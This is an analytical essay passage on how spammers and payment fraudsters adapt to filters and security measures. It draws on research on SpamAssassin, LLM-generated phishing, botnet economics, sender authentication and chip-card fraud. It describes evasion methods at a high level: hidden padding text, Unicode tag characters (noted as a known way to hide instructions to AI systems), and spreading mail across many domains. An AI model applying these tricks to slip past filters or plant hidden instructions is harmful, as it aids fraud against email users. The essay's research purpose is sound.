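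*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's way of dealing with odd spellings. RETVec is a text encoder, a program that turns words into lists of numbers for a classifier to use. Most encoders have a fixed vocabulary, so an odd spelling comes out as an unknown word or as meaningless fragments. RETVec has no vocabulary and instead takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, 384 digits in all. A small neural network with 230,000 parameters then compresses these into 256 numbers.

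To train the network on altered spellings, Bursztein and colleagues collected 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, added random strings, and made 20 copies of each, 16 of them with typing errors. The network learned to give copies of the same word similar numbers and different words dissimilar ones. It should therefore usually give a misspelling that was not in its training data numbers close to those of the original word. In their tests, classifiers that used RETVec were about 1 percent more accurate than those with other encoders on ordinary text, and up to 15 percent more resilient when a fifth of the words contained errors.

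Google (2023) reported that the new encoder raised the Gmail spam classifier's detection rate by 38 percent, lowered its false positive rate by 19.4 percent, and cut its use of Google's specialised processors by 83 percent. Google did not publish the starting rates, so a 38 percent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 69 percent or from 70 to 97 percent. But both kinds of error fell at once, so the gain must have come from better information about the messages, not from a different threshold. Fawcett predicted in 2003 that filter makers would have to put more of their effort into improving that information.

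It is harder to say how spammers responded. Amadeo wrote that messages full of look-alikes had regularly reached his inbox in the first half of 2023 but had not been a problem in the last few months. Dalmiere and colleagues found only one such message among their 386 from 2024. Both observations are consistent with the trick having stopped working, but Amadeo's covers only his own inbox, and Dalmiere and colleagues' has no earlier count for comparison. Google expects spammers to react. Writing in December, Wen (2024) reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model trained on spam was blocking 20 percent more of it in Gmail, and that a second wave usually arrives around that time of year as attackers adjust.

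### Setting old filters against new spam

A history like this shows the order of the moves but doesn't establish that each one caused the next. Biologists who study hosts and parasites have the same problem, and one of their solutions is the time-shift test. They store samples of both species at intervals, for example by freezing bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Later they revive the samples and expose hosts from one date to parasites from that date and from earlier and later ones.

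Suppose viruses from generation 50 infect bacteria from generation 40 easily and bacteria from generation 60 hardly at all. The bacteria must have become more resistant to those viruses. If viruses from generation 60 infect the generation-50 bacteria better than viruses from generation 40 do, the viruses have improved too. In a steady escalation, the later side has the advantage however far apart the samples are. If the two sides evolve in cycles, parasites do best against hosts from about their own time or slightly earlier, and worse against hosts from the distant past. Researchers can also breed the parasite with a host kept from evolving, which shows how much the parasite changes when the host does not.

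Guerra and colleagues ran a similar experiment on spam, with filters in the role of hosts. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that decoy addresses had received between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules about a message's content and switched off those that consult outside blacklists, because nobody had kept old copies of the lists.

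The rules changed quickly. The 2003 release dropped 347 of the 655 rules in the 2002 release and added 283. Guerra and colleagues counted how many of each release's new rules matched the average message in each year of the archive. For every release, the count peaked around its release year. It then fell, except for the 2009 release, which was too recent to judge.

Guerra and colleagues also defined the best release for each message as the one that matched the most rules on it. Every release except the oldest was best for a larger share of spam from the year before it came out than from any other year. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was best for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006 but less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. Old tricks never disappeared completely, though. The 2009 release was best for about 60 percent of the spam from 2010, and older releases were best for the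 rest. The researchers suggest that some senders kept using old bulk-mail software or still believed in its methods.

Finally, they compared how common each feature was before and after a SpamAssassin rule for it appeared. The table shows some of the largest increases and decreases.

| Feature of the message | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message ID in the style of Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
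| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Drug name given as the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer identifies itself by a string of numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |

### How many tricks died out

Two other studies sorted spam tricks by what became of them. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb borrowed terms from biology, calling a trick extinct if its share of spam fell to about zero and coexistent if it survived to the end of the study. They grouped the rest, which fluctuated strongly or mixed several patterns, as complex. In *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. Both studies used SpamAssassin's rules to detect the tricks.

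| Study | Died out | Persisted | Fluctuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and Webb | 48% | 13% | 39% |
| Irwin and Friedman | 51% | 31% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half the tricks died out, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because their methods and data differed. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. They also used a later version of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the roughly 800 tests in the earlier one, and had about 3,400 messages a month, compared with Pu and Webb's roughly 39,000.

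Their definition of extinction is also broad. It includes tricks that were hardly ever present, and a trick cannot count as persistent if it is missing from the final month. A trick used in one message out of 3,000 would, by chance, be missing from a month of 3,400 messages about one time in three. Some of the 51 percent may therefore have been rare throughout and never declined. Irwin and Friedman themselves say the differences severely limit the comparison.

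Guerra and colleagues summarise an earlier study, Sullivan's *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004), which concluded that spam evolves slowly. The study applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 messages and used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. One component, which stayed constant over time, accounted for 70 percent of the variation between messages. Another, which changed over time, accounted for 16 percent.

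Sullivan's result is compatible with individual tricks changing quickly, because a sender can replace one disguise with another and leave the rest of the message unchanged. When Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases could catch them, the largest group, 41 percent, was what they call classical spam. Every release caught most of it, from 57 percent for the 2002 release to 98 percent for the 2007 one. But a study of this kind does not count a new disguise as a change until someone writes a rule for it, because SpamAssassin's rules cover only the tricks its developers already know.

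### Would the tricks have declined anyway?

Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a new filter release detects their methods and then abandon those methods. The measurements are consistent with this conclusion, but most of them would look much the same if no spammer had reacted.

Filter developers write rules for the spam they have already collected. If spam changes over time for any reason (concept drift), a release should fit the previous year's spam best, even if no spammer knows about it.

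The timing of the rules can also make them appear to kill tricks that would have declined anyway. Suppose every trick naturally lasts four years, perhaps because it comes with a particular bulk-mail program. Its share of spam rises steadily from zero to 20 percent over two years, then falls back to zero over the next two. If the developers start writing a rule when the share reaches 10 percent, after one year, and publish it a year later, the rule comes out exactly at the peak, just as the trick begins to decline.

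Real developers worked somewhat like this. Guerra and colleagues infer that SpamAssassin's rules mainly addressed kinds of spam that made up at least 10 percent of the total. As expected, the ten features that fell most in their data had all started at 10 percent of spam or more, and the ten that rose most had all started at 3 percent or less. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a feature found in 1 percent of spam cannot fall by 22 points. But it also means that the most dramatic extinctions involved the tricks most likely to be near their peak.

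Spammers' use of HTML tricks to hide words seems to have begun declining before SpamAssassin had rules against them. Pu and Webb found that these tricks grew in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year, and they attributed the decline to filters. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules for the tricks first appeared in its June 2004 release and took this as support, but those rules came too late to have started the decline. Other filters may have started it, since Fawcett reported in 2003 that some were already removing bogus HTML.

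Part of the drop from 65 to 30 percent between 2006 and 2007 may also reflect the loss of one decoy address. Wang and colleagues, who used the same archive, report that its owner attributed a surge in 2006 to this address, which had been receiving more and more spam, most of it duplicates. The owner disabled it after that year. The measure is relative, so release 3.2.0 could have caught just as much spam in 2007 as in 2006 and still lost its place as the best if the 2009 release matched one more rule on each message.

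Some spam did not change at all in response to better filters. SpamAssassin's 2007 and 2009 releases caught almost all of one large group of messages that earlier releases had mostly missed, yet this group still made up nearly half of the spam in the archive's last years. Many recipients did not have an up-to-date copy of SpamAssassin, so being caught on some servers may not have mattered much to the spammers.

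A better test would compare pairs of spam tricks that were equally common at the same time, where developers wrote a filter rule against only one of them. If the targeted trick declined faster, the rule would probably be the reason. This would partly make up for the missing control, since nobody can observe how spam would have changed if filters had stayed the same.

The appearance of a new spam trick is stronger evidence that spammers react to filters than its disappearance is. Spammers hide a Wikipedia article in an advertisement or write "v.ia.g.ra" only to get past a filter. But a trick can disappear for many reasons, including a new version of the sender's software, so the extinction figures add little to the case for co-evolution.

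### Spam written by language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could produce fluent, varied text at almost no cost. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured how widely spammers adopted LLMs. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

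It estimated that language models had written at least 51 percent of the spam by April 2025. The figure was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which the sender typically asks a senior employee, such as the head of finance, to transfer money. These messages are few and carefully targeted, so their senders gain less from a tool for mass production.

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a given email, and detection programs make mistakes. The team measured those mistakes using emails sent before ChatGPT's release. People had almost certainly written these, so any that a detector flagged were false positives. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 3 percent of the old emails and 40 percent of the new ones. If a share t of the new emails is machine-written, the detector flags at most t + (1 − t) × 0.03 of them. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives t =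 0.37/0.97, or about 38 percent. The true share is higher if the detector misses some machine-written messages, so such estimates are minimums. The team tried three detectors, also tested them on emails it had generated itself, and based its figures on the most precise.

The calibration assumes that people's own writing did not change in ways that make the detector misclassify it. If spammers who write their own messages have started to imitate the style of language models, the detector will count some of those messages as machine-written.

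A larger limit is that the data include only spam that Barracuda caught. The machine-written share of all spam is higher than 51 percent if such spam evades detection more often, and lower if filters catch it more easily. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Hao as saying that the better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, but it can't be established from detected spam alone.

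The senders changed their wording more than their methods. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some appeared to be reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which wording gets past defences and which persuades more people to click. Lowd and Meek used similar trial and error in their attacks on Hotmail filters. Rewording can also help spam get past filters that look for copies of known messages.

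The shift should not be attributed entirely to filters, though, since other writers also adopted language models over the same period. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of a sample of English-language web pages as of July 2026, and the share had risen since late 2022. The sample includes many old pages, and Pew used a different detector, so its figure is not directly comparable to the 51 percent. Still, it suggests that many spammers would have adopted language models even without filters.

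Language models may matter more for personalising messages than for polishing them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which researchers used each person's email address to search the web for information about them, then had a language model write a message based on what they found. Recipients clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic phishing messages, whether people or a language model had written the generic ones.

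### Measurements from 2026

Spam still made up about 45 percent of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (The Standard, *Kaspersky Reports 15% Growth in Malicious Email Attacks in 2025*, 2026). Several measurements from 2026 show spammers using old disguises in new forms.

Some spammers pad their messages with innocent text to mislead filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing messages since April that promised shoppers rewards or gift cards and also contained hidden stories and notes. Innocent words such as "puppy" and "book" diluted suspicious ones such as "rewards" and "expires". The senders hid the text in several ways at once, for example by shrinking its visible area to nothing and moving it thousands of pixels off the screen, so that it would stay hidden if one method failed.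 Barracuda, which sells email security, says that the padding can also mislead filters built on language models, because many of these process the code without distinguishing the parts the recipient can see. Spammers were already exploiting this difference between a message's code and its displayed text in 2003.

Microsoft (2026) followed a single trick almost from start to finish. Unicode contains a little-used set of "tag" characters that most programs do not display. Security researchers had made them well known as a way to hide instructions to AI systems inside ordinary text. In February 2026 someone began using them to split words such as "funding" in fake offers of business loans. Microsoft's detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volume peaked at 2.37 million, fell by about 80 percent by late March, and dropped sharply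 again after 15 May.

The rule's first version also caught harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because Unicode builds those three emojis from tag characters. Once Microsoft excluded these emojis, tag characters became a strong sign of abuse, as comments inside words had been two decades earlier.

The sender's campaign began before the trick appeared and continued after it stopped. A before-and-after count would show that the trick had disappeared, but not that the sender was still active. The rule for tag characters probably did not end the trick either. Microsoft says that its other defences, such as checks on senders and links, flagged more than 99 percent of the messages without relying on the hidden characters. The sender may have dropped the trick because it achieved so little, but Microsoft does not establish the reason.

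The longest comparison comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*. They used a language model to classify 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, and compared them with an older collection from 2015 to 2025. The share of fake invoices that asked for contact away from the web, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7 percent in 2015 to 46.9 percent in 2025. In the last year, the share that asked the recipient to follow a link fell from 54.1 to 33.6 percent.

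A phone number gives a filter no link to check, so this could be a response to better checking of links. But messages about the recipient's online accounts faced the same filters, and in every year 90 to 99 percent of them asked for a click. The difference may be that stealing a password requires a fake login page, and therefore a link, while someone with a fake invoice can talk the victim into paying over the phone. If so, filters may have put pressure on both kinds of sender, but only the invoice senders could do without links.

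## Raising the cost of each attempt: sender checks, payment processing and the economics of spam

Spam survives, even though the large providers keep nearly all of it out of their users' inboxes, because sending costs so little that a handful of buyers can pay for millions of wasted messages. A campaign makes money when

D × r × m > S × c

where S is the number of messages sent, c is the cost of sending one, D is the number delivered, r is the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, and m is the sender's profit per sale.

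Filters reduce D and r, but if the campaign still covers its costs, the sender can recover the lost income by sending more. The measures in this section mainly affect the other two terms, c and m.

### The Storm pharmacy campaign

The hardest term to measure is r, because the obvious way to find it is to send spam and count the buyers. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) instead used spam sent by Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely by its owners). The computers that sent the spam received their instructions through other hijacked computers. The researchers infected eight of their own machines to act as these go-betweens, then altered the instructions passing through, replacing the link to an online pharmacy with a link to a copy they had built.

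The copy worked normally until a customer clicked "Checkout", then returned an error. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, though some of those customers might have changed their minds or had their cards refused. Recipients got the same spam they would have got anyway, but its links led to a harmless site. The table shows the results for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
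|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Online pharmacies typically paid the advertiser a commission of 40 to 50 percent, so m was at most about $49 and the sender's income about $1,370. Renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million messages, or nearly $28,000 for this campaign. A sender who paid that price would have lost more than $26,000, and would have broken even only if the price had fallen to about $4 per million.

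Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so the spam was presumably profitable. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's owners were advertising on their own account, because the pharmacy campaign used almost the same mix of target addresses as the messages that spread Storm itself, which only the owners would send. If so, their main cost was the wages of perhaps two or three programmers. The eight machines handled about 1.5 percent of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day before the pharmacy took its share.

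These figures come from one campaign with 28 buyers. By chance alone, an identical campaign could easily have had 20 buyers or 40, and the researchers warn against applying their rates elsewhere.

Probably few of the buyers used the big webmail services. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail put about 7 in every 100,000 of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, and Hotmail put none. But many smaller domains seemed to have no effective filter. Blacklists also identified sending computers quickly. Of the hijacked machines that were not yet on one widely used list but later joined it, half did so within an hour and a half. The campaign continued because Storm had plenty of other machines.

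### A price on every message

One way to raise c is to charge for each message. Few people wanted to pay money for email, so Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that senders spend computing time instead. The best-known version of this "proof-of-work" scheme is Adam Back's hashcash. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and keeps changing that number until the hash starts with enough zeros. Each additional binary zero doubles the expected work, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. The text includes the recipient's address, so the sender needs a new solution for every recipient.

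In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Running a PC all day cost at most $1, including electricity and an internet connection, and a spammer might want to earn another $1. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and they thought that price could return. At that price, 2,000 messages would bring in the $2. To limit a PC to about that many a day, the puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

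The price of 0.1 cents depended on a response rate of 0.003 percent, taken from newspaper reports. Kanich and colleagues later measured a rate about 1/370 of that. At their rate, advertisers could have paid far less, and a much easier puzzle would have made spam unprofitable for a spammer who bought computers.

But spammers who use hijacked computers don't pay for the hardware or the electricity. Laurie and Clayton therefore did a second calculation, which does not depend on the response rate. In June 2004 people were sending about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, and spammers about 47 billion. To cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to limit spammers to 250 million messages a day. If they controlled a million computers, each could send 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, or almost six minutes. A million was realistic,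 since one security company estimated that a single virus, MyDoom, had infected that many computers in January.

The average honest computer sent about 60 messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which is well under a limit of 250. But at a large British internet provider, 1.56 percent of customers sent more than four times the average. People also tend to switch on their computers and send several messages at once, while a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night. The limit works out to about 11 messages an hour, and 13 percent of customers sent more than that in an hour.

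Even a six-minute puzzle might not have made spam unprofitable. At Storm's rate of sales, the 250 messages a computer could send each day would earn about a tenth of a cent in commission. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues reported in *Click Trajectories* (2011) that criminals could buy infected computers in Asia for half a cent to a cent each. At that price, a computer would pay for itself in five to ten days.

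Back objected that Laurie and Clayton's calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had wanted to test the pure version and that the alternatives brought many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed setting the puzzle only for messages that a filter already suspects. An honest sender whom the filter misjudged would be delayed but could still get the message through.

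John Levine reported on CircleID in 2006 that Dwork herself had come to agree that hijacked computers made the puzzles unusable. He also described a proposal to combine the puzzles with a reputation for each sending computer, since more than 95 percent of computers that suddenly start sending mail are sending spam.

### Making senders identify themselves

A reputation needs an identity to attach to, and email did not originally provide a reliable one. Anyone can put any address on the "From" line. Three standards now help receivers to check it:

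- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC checks that the domain on the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

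Domain owners were slow to adopt sender checks. Earlier surveys reviewed in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on 37 to 54 percent of the million most popular domains.

None of these standards shows that the recipient wants a message. A spammer can buy a domain for a dollar or so and set up all three correctly. But filters can then track that domain, and the spammer has to buy another once it has a bad reputation. Spammers can get computing time from a botnet, but not new domains.

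In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click, and keep spam complaints below a set rate. Yahoo adopted similar rules, and Microsoft followed in mid-2025, according to PowerDMARC's *Gmail Enforcement 2025*.

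Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk senders to have SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, although the record may specify no action when a message fails. Complaints should stay below 0.1 percent and never reach 0.3 percent, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. The rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to accounts Google hosts for organisations.

Google began with temporary errors, which let senders fix the problem and try again, and started rejecting some messages in April 2024. In November 2025 it increased both temporary and permanent rejections without changing its requirements, according to Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025). Messages without proper authentication can now bounce. Google does not automatically reject marketing mail that lacks a one-click unsubscribe option, but it refuses to help those senders with delivery problems. The same applies to senders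 with too many complaints, whose mail is also more likely to land in the spam folder.

Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google's own results from 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion. If both figures cover the same period, about 143 billion still arrived.

They measure how many senders identify themselves, not how much spam people receive. The number of unauthenticated messages would fall if honest newsletters added the missing records, even if every spammer carried on as before. Scam reports are a more direct measure, and according to Wen, Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google had also introduced new AI filters that year, so the drop cannot all be credited to the sender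 rules.

Google counts all the mail from one main domain together, so someone sending a million messages a day could stay below the 5,000-message threshold by dividing them among about 200 domains. If each domain cost a dollar and lasted one day, this would add $200 per million messages, two and a half times what it cost to rent a botnet to send them in 2008.

Spammers who send more careful messages may pay much more. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that replacing domains that filters have learned to distrust costs about one cent per message, or $10,000 per million. A pharmacy spammer who earns $49 per sale would need one sale for every 4,900 messages to cover that cost, while the Storm botnet made one for every 12 million.

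These rules also burden honest senders. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email delivery services, 36.9 percent of senders were unfamiliar with the new requirements, though many of them send too little mail to need to do much. A company that reaches the bulk threshold on a single day permanently counts as a bulk sender. Forwarded messages can fail SPF because they arrive from a server that is not on the original domain's list, so Google exempts them and mailing lists from the DMARC matching rule.

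According to Forbes, marketers report that fewer people open or click on their messages, and that only recipients who already engage with a brand still see its mail in their inboxes. Many recipients will be glad of this, though someone who likes a newsletter but rarely clicks on anything in it may stop seeing it.

### The banks behind the shops

The third approach is to reduce m. By 2010 most spammers who advertised goods worked on commission for "affiliate programs", which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged the deliveries. Levchenko and colleagues traced this chain from message to product by collecting nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, sorting the shops by affiliate program, and buying goods from them.

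One purchase began with a Viagra advertisement sent by a botnet called Grum. The shop's domain came from a Russian registrar, and its website ran on a computer in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the bank that received the money was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai in India. Any of these suppliers could have interrupted the sale, but the shop's operators could have replaced some much more easily than others.

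A domain could cost less than a dollar, and basic hosting that stayed up despite complaints cost about $30 a month. One Russian registrar handled almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains, but a seller could quickly switch to another. Payment was a chokepoint because few banks handled it. A shop needs an account with a bank in a card network such as Visa or MasterCard to accept cards. Only 13 banks received the money from the 76 purchases that the researchers could trace. Three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, which covered medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

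That share depends on the assumption that all shops in one affiliate program used the same bank, which held in nearly all the test purchases. Few banks would knowingly accept these shops as customers, and the researchers found no provider that would open an account in under five days. In four more months of purchases, only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse certain payments to listed banks, and that a few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

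The card networks and brand owners soon began to pressure the sellers' banks. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, set stricter conditions for banks that took them on, and raised its fines. Manufacturers made test purchases of counterfeit goods and complained to the card networks, which told the sellers' banks to act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by trying to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy and 15 software programs over two years. Whenever a program stopped using a payment account, they recorded what happened to their next order.

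| Next order after the account closed | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No payment succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Pharmacies usually moved to another bank after a complaint, and they were no more likely to lose the ability to take payments than after an account closed without one. Moving was still expensive, and one advertiser complained on a forum that "Visa is burning us with napalm." Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who had to leave could forfeit more than $1 million.

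Software sellers seem to have suffered more, but the table alone is weak evidence because a difference based on 16 accounts could be due to chance. A Latvian bank that several of these sellers used also failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons. But messages to advertisers support the finding. One program told them it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A forum member declared the trade in decline and reported a week later that all the software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because one large manufacturer pursued every program and every new account it opened.

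The surviving sellers adapted by trying to identify the test buyers. Some phoned new customers, and others asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Like a spam filter that blocks legitimate mail, these checks also turned away real customers. One advertiser said that only about 10 percent of orders were going through after a pharmacy program began asking for photo identification.

Other sellers changed their products or disguised their payments. Two programs that sold software dropped the products of the manufacturer that had complained, which left it no grounds for further complaints, and they kept their banks. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. In 2010 about 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business. By the last two months of the study, about 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery store.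 One program that sold software took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin failed, by all accounts, because most customers wanted to pay by card.

The method is less useful against many current scams, such as the fake invoices and threats to release embarrassing material that Wen described in 2024, because the senders have no branded product for a manufacturer to buy and trace. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes how online criminals increasingly buy what they need from specialists, so these senders may depend on other services that few people provide.

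### What cheap writing changes

Language models have lowered the cost of writing, which was never a large part of the cost of bulk spam. According to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a model can write a message tailored to one person for 0.2 to 0.4 cents. That is at least $2,000 per million messages, or 25 times the cost of sending them through a rented botnet in 2008. A bulk sender would do better to have the model write a few versions and reuse them.

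The saving is much larger for targeted fraud, where a person used to research and write each message. *PhishGen* (2026) also reports that one model could build a fake website in 22 seconds for 0.2 cents. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) cites a 9- to 900-fold drop over three years in the cost of a given level of model performance.

The 2024 phishing study assumed that each message cost four cents for the model and one cent for domains. It valued each success at $136, so a sender needed one success in about 2,700 messages to cover those costs. If the model costs 0.3 cents per message, one in about 10,500 is enough. Senders actually need a higher success rate than this, because the study left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

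Domains now account for about three quarters of the total cost. If writing became free, the break-even rate would fall only to one success in 13,600 messages. If filters made each domain last half as long, it would rise to about one in 5,900.

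## Displacement: how payment fraud moves when one route is closed

When an online pharmacy lost its bank because of a complaint to the card networks, it usually found another. Criminologists call it displacement when attackers switch to another route, target or method after theirs is blocked. Payment fraud is the best of the four contests for studying displacement, because banks have recorded losses separately for each kind of payment through several large changes in security. It is easy to see losses fall on one route and rise on another, but much harder to show that one change caused the other.

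### How a bank scores a payment

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card must decide almost immediately whether to approve the payment. A program compares the payment with the account's past use and with known frauds, and estimates the probability that a thief is making it. Depending on the estimate, the bank approves the payment, asks the customer for more proof of identity, or declines it.

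Fawcett and Provost's system for catching cloned phones already worked this way in 1997. It searched records of known fraud for patterns, such as night-time calls from a particular part of New York. It then measured how often each customer normally made such calls, and raised an alarm when a day's calls departed too far from that customer's habits.

Banks now keep much more detailed profiles of their customers. According to an article on card fraud by the British consumer organisation Which?, a bank can record how customers type and touch the screen, and which browser and wi-fi network they prefer. It can also detect when a customer is on a phone call while making a payment, which may mean that a scammer is coaching them. Jim Winters, who runs the economic crime team at the lender Nationwide, said monitoring test payments had been one of its successes. Thieves often try many stolen cards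 at once to see which still work, and the burst of attempts reveals the fraud.

Fraud is harder to learn from than spam, partly because it is much rarer. Nearly half of all email is spam, but only 0.172 percent of payments were fraudulent in the European card data on which Roussillon and Loiseau tested their game model. If a bank scores a million such payments, catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest payments, it will flag 1,548 frauds and 9,983 honest payments. About 87 percent of the payments it flags will therefore be honest. A program that approved every payment would be right 99.8 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud detector.

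Labels also arrive late. A reader recognises spam within seconds, but a cardholder may not notice a false purchase until the statement comes, and the dispute then takes time to reach the shop. American Banker's *EMV, year two* cites a 2015 estimate by Kount, a fraud-detection company, that merchants wait 60 to 90 days. With a 75-day delay, a model trained today has no confirmed examples of a trick that appeared two months ago. The wait can be far longer for scams. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking trade association, says victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened.

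The bank also learns little from the payments it refuses. It eventually finds out whether it was right to approve a payment, because the customer either disputes it or doesn't. But unless the customer gets in touch, the bank cannot tell whether a refused payment came from a thief or an honest shopper. If it trains its next model only on approved payments, the training data will contain few examples of the frauds that the old model was best at stopping, and the new model may start letting them through. The bank could approve a small random sample of suspicious payments to learn which are fraudulent, but it would lose money on the ones that are.

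### Chip cards and remote purchases

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be used again. Britain launched chip cards with PINs in 2006, and counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen almost continuously since 2008.

Thieves kept copying the magnetic stripes that cards still carried, and used the counterfeits in countries whose machines did not yet read chips. This became harder as more countries adopted chips. UK Finance puts counterfeit card losses at £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025.

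A chip doesn't protect purchases made online or by phone, where the buyer only needs the card's details. Fraud on these remote purchases came to £423.5 million in 2025, or 71 percent of all losses on British cards. Remote fraud jumped in Australia, Canada, France and the UK after they adopted chips, according to the Boston Fed's *Mitigating Fraud Risk* (2016). *Payment card fraud*, a paper in the Journal of Credit Risk, reports that remote fraud became the dominant form in Europe and the United States as chips reduced fraud in shops and at cash machines.

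Remote fraud can come to account for most losses without any thief changing methods. If losses in shops fall from 60 to 20 while remote losses stay at 40, the remote share rises from 40 to 67 percent. Online shopping was growing quickly in the same years, so to show displacement one has to find that remote fraud grew more than it would have anyway.

This became a dispute in the United States, which moved to chips later than many other countries. Its card networks pushed the change by shifting liability. From October 2015, according to the Kansas City Fed, a shop bore the loss from in-person fraud on a chip card if it had not installed a terminal that could read the chip. If both the shop and the bank had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank remained liable. Shops therefore had to pay for new terminals or accept the losses, and many already worried that fraud would move online.

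In American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*, card brands said that chips had not caused online fraud to spike. Mark Horwedel, head of the Merchant Advisory Group, was unconvinced, though he accepted that the growth of online shopping was part of the reason for the rise. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since the card networks were promoting chips and the merchants were paying for them. Digital Transactions' *Booming E-Commerce Will Make CNP Fraud Soar, Not Conversion to EMV* reported a forecast by the research firm Javelin that attributed the coming rise in fraud to the growth of online shopping. But Julie Conroy of the research firm Aite said in American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?* that in several countries remote fraud was growing faster than online shopping.

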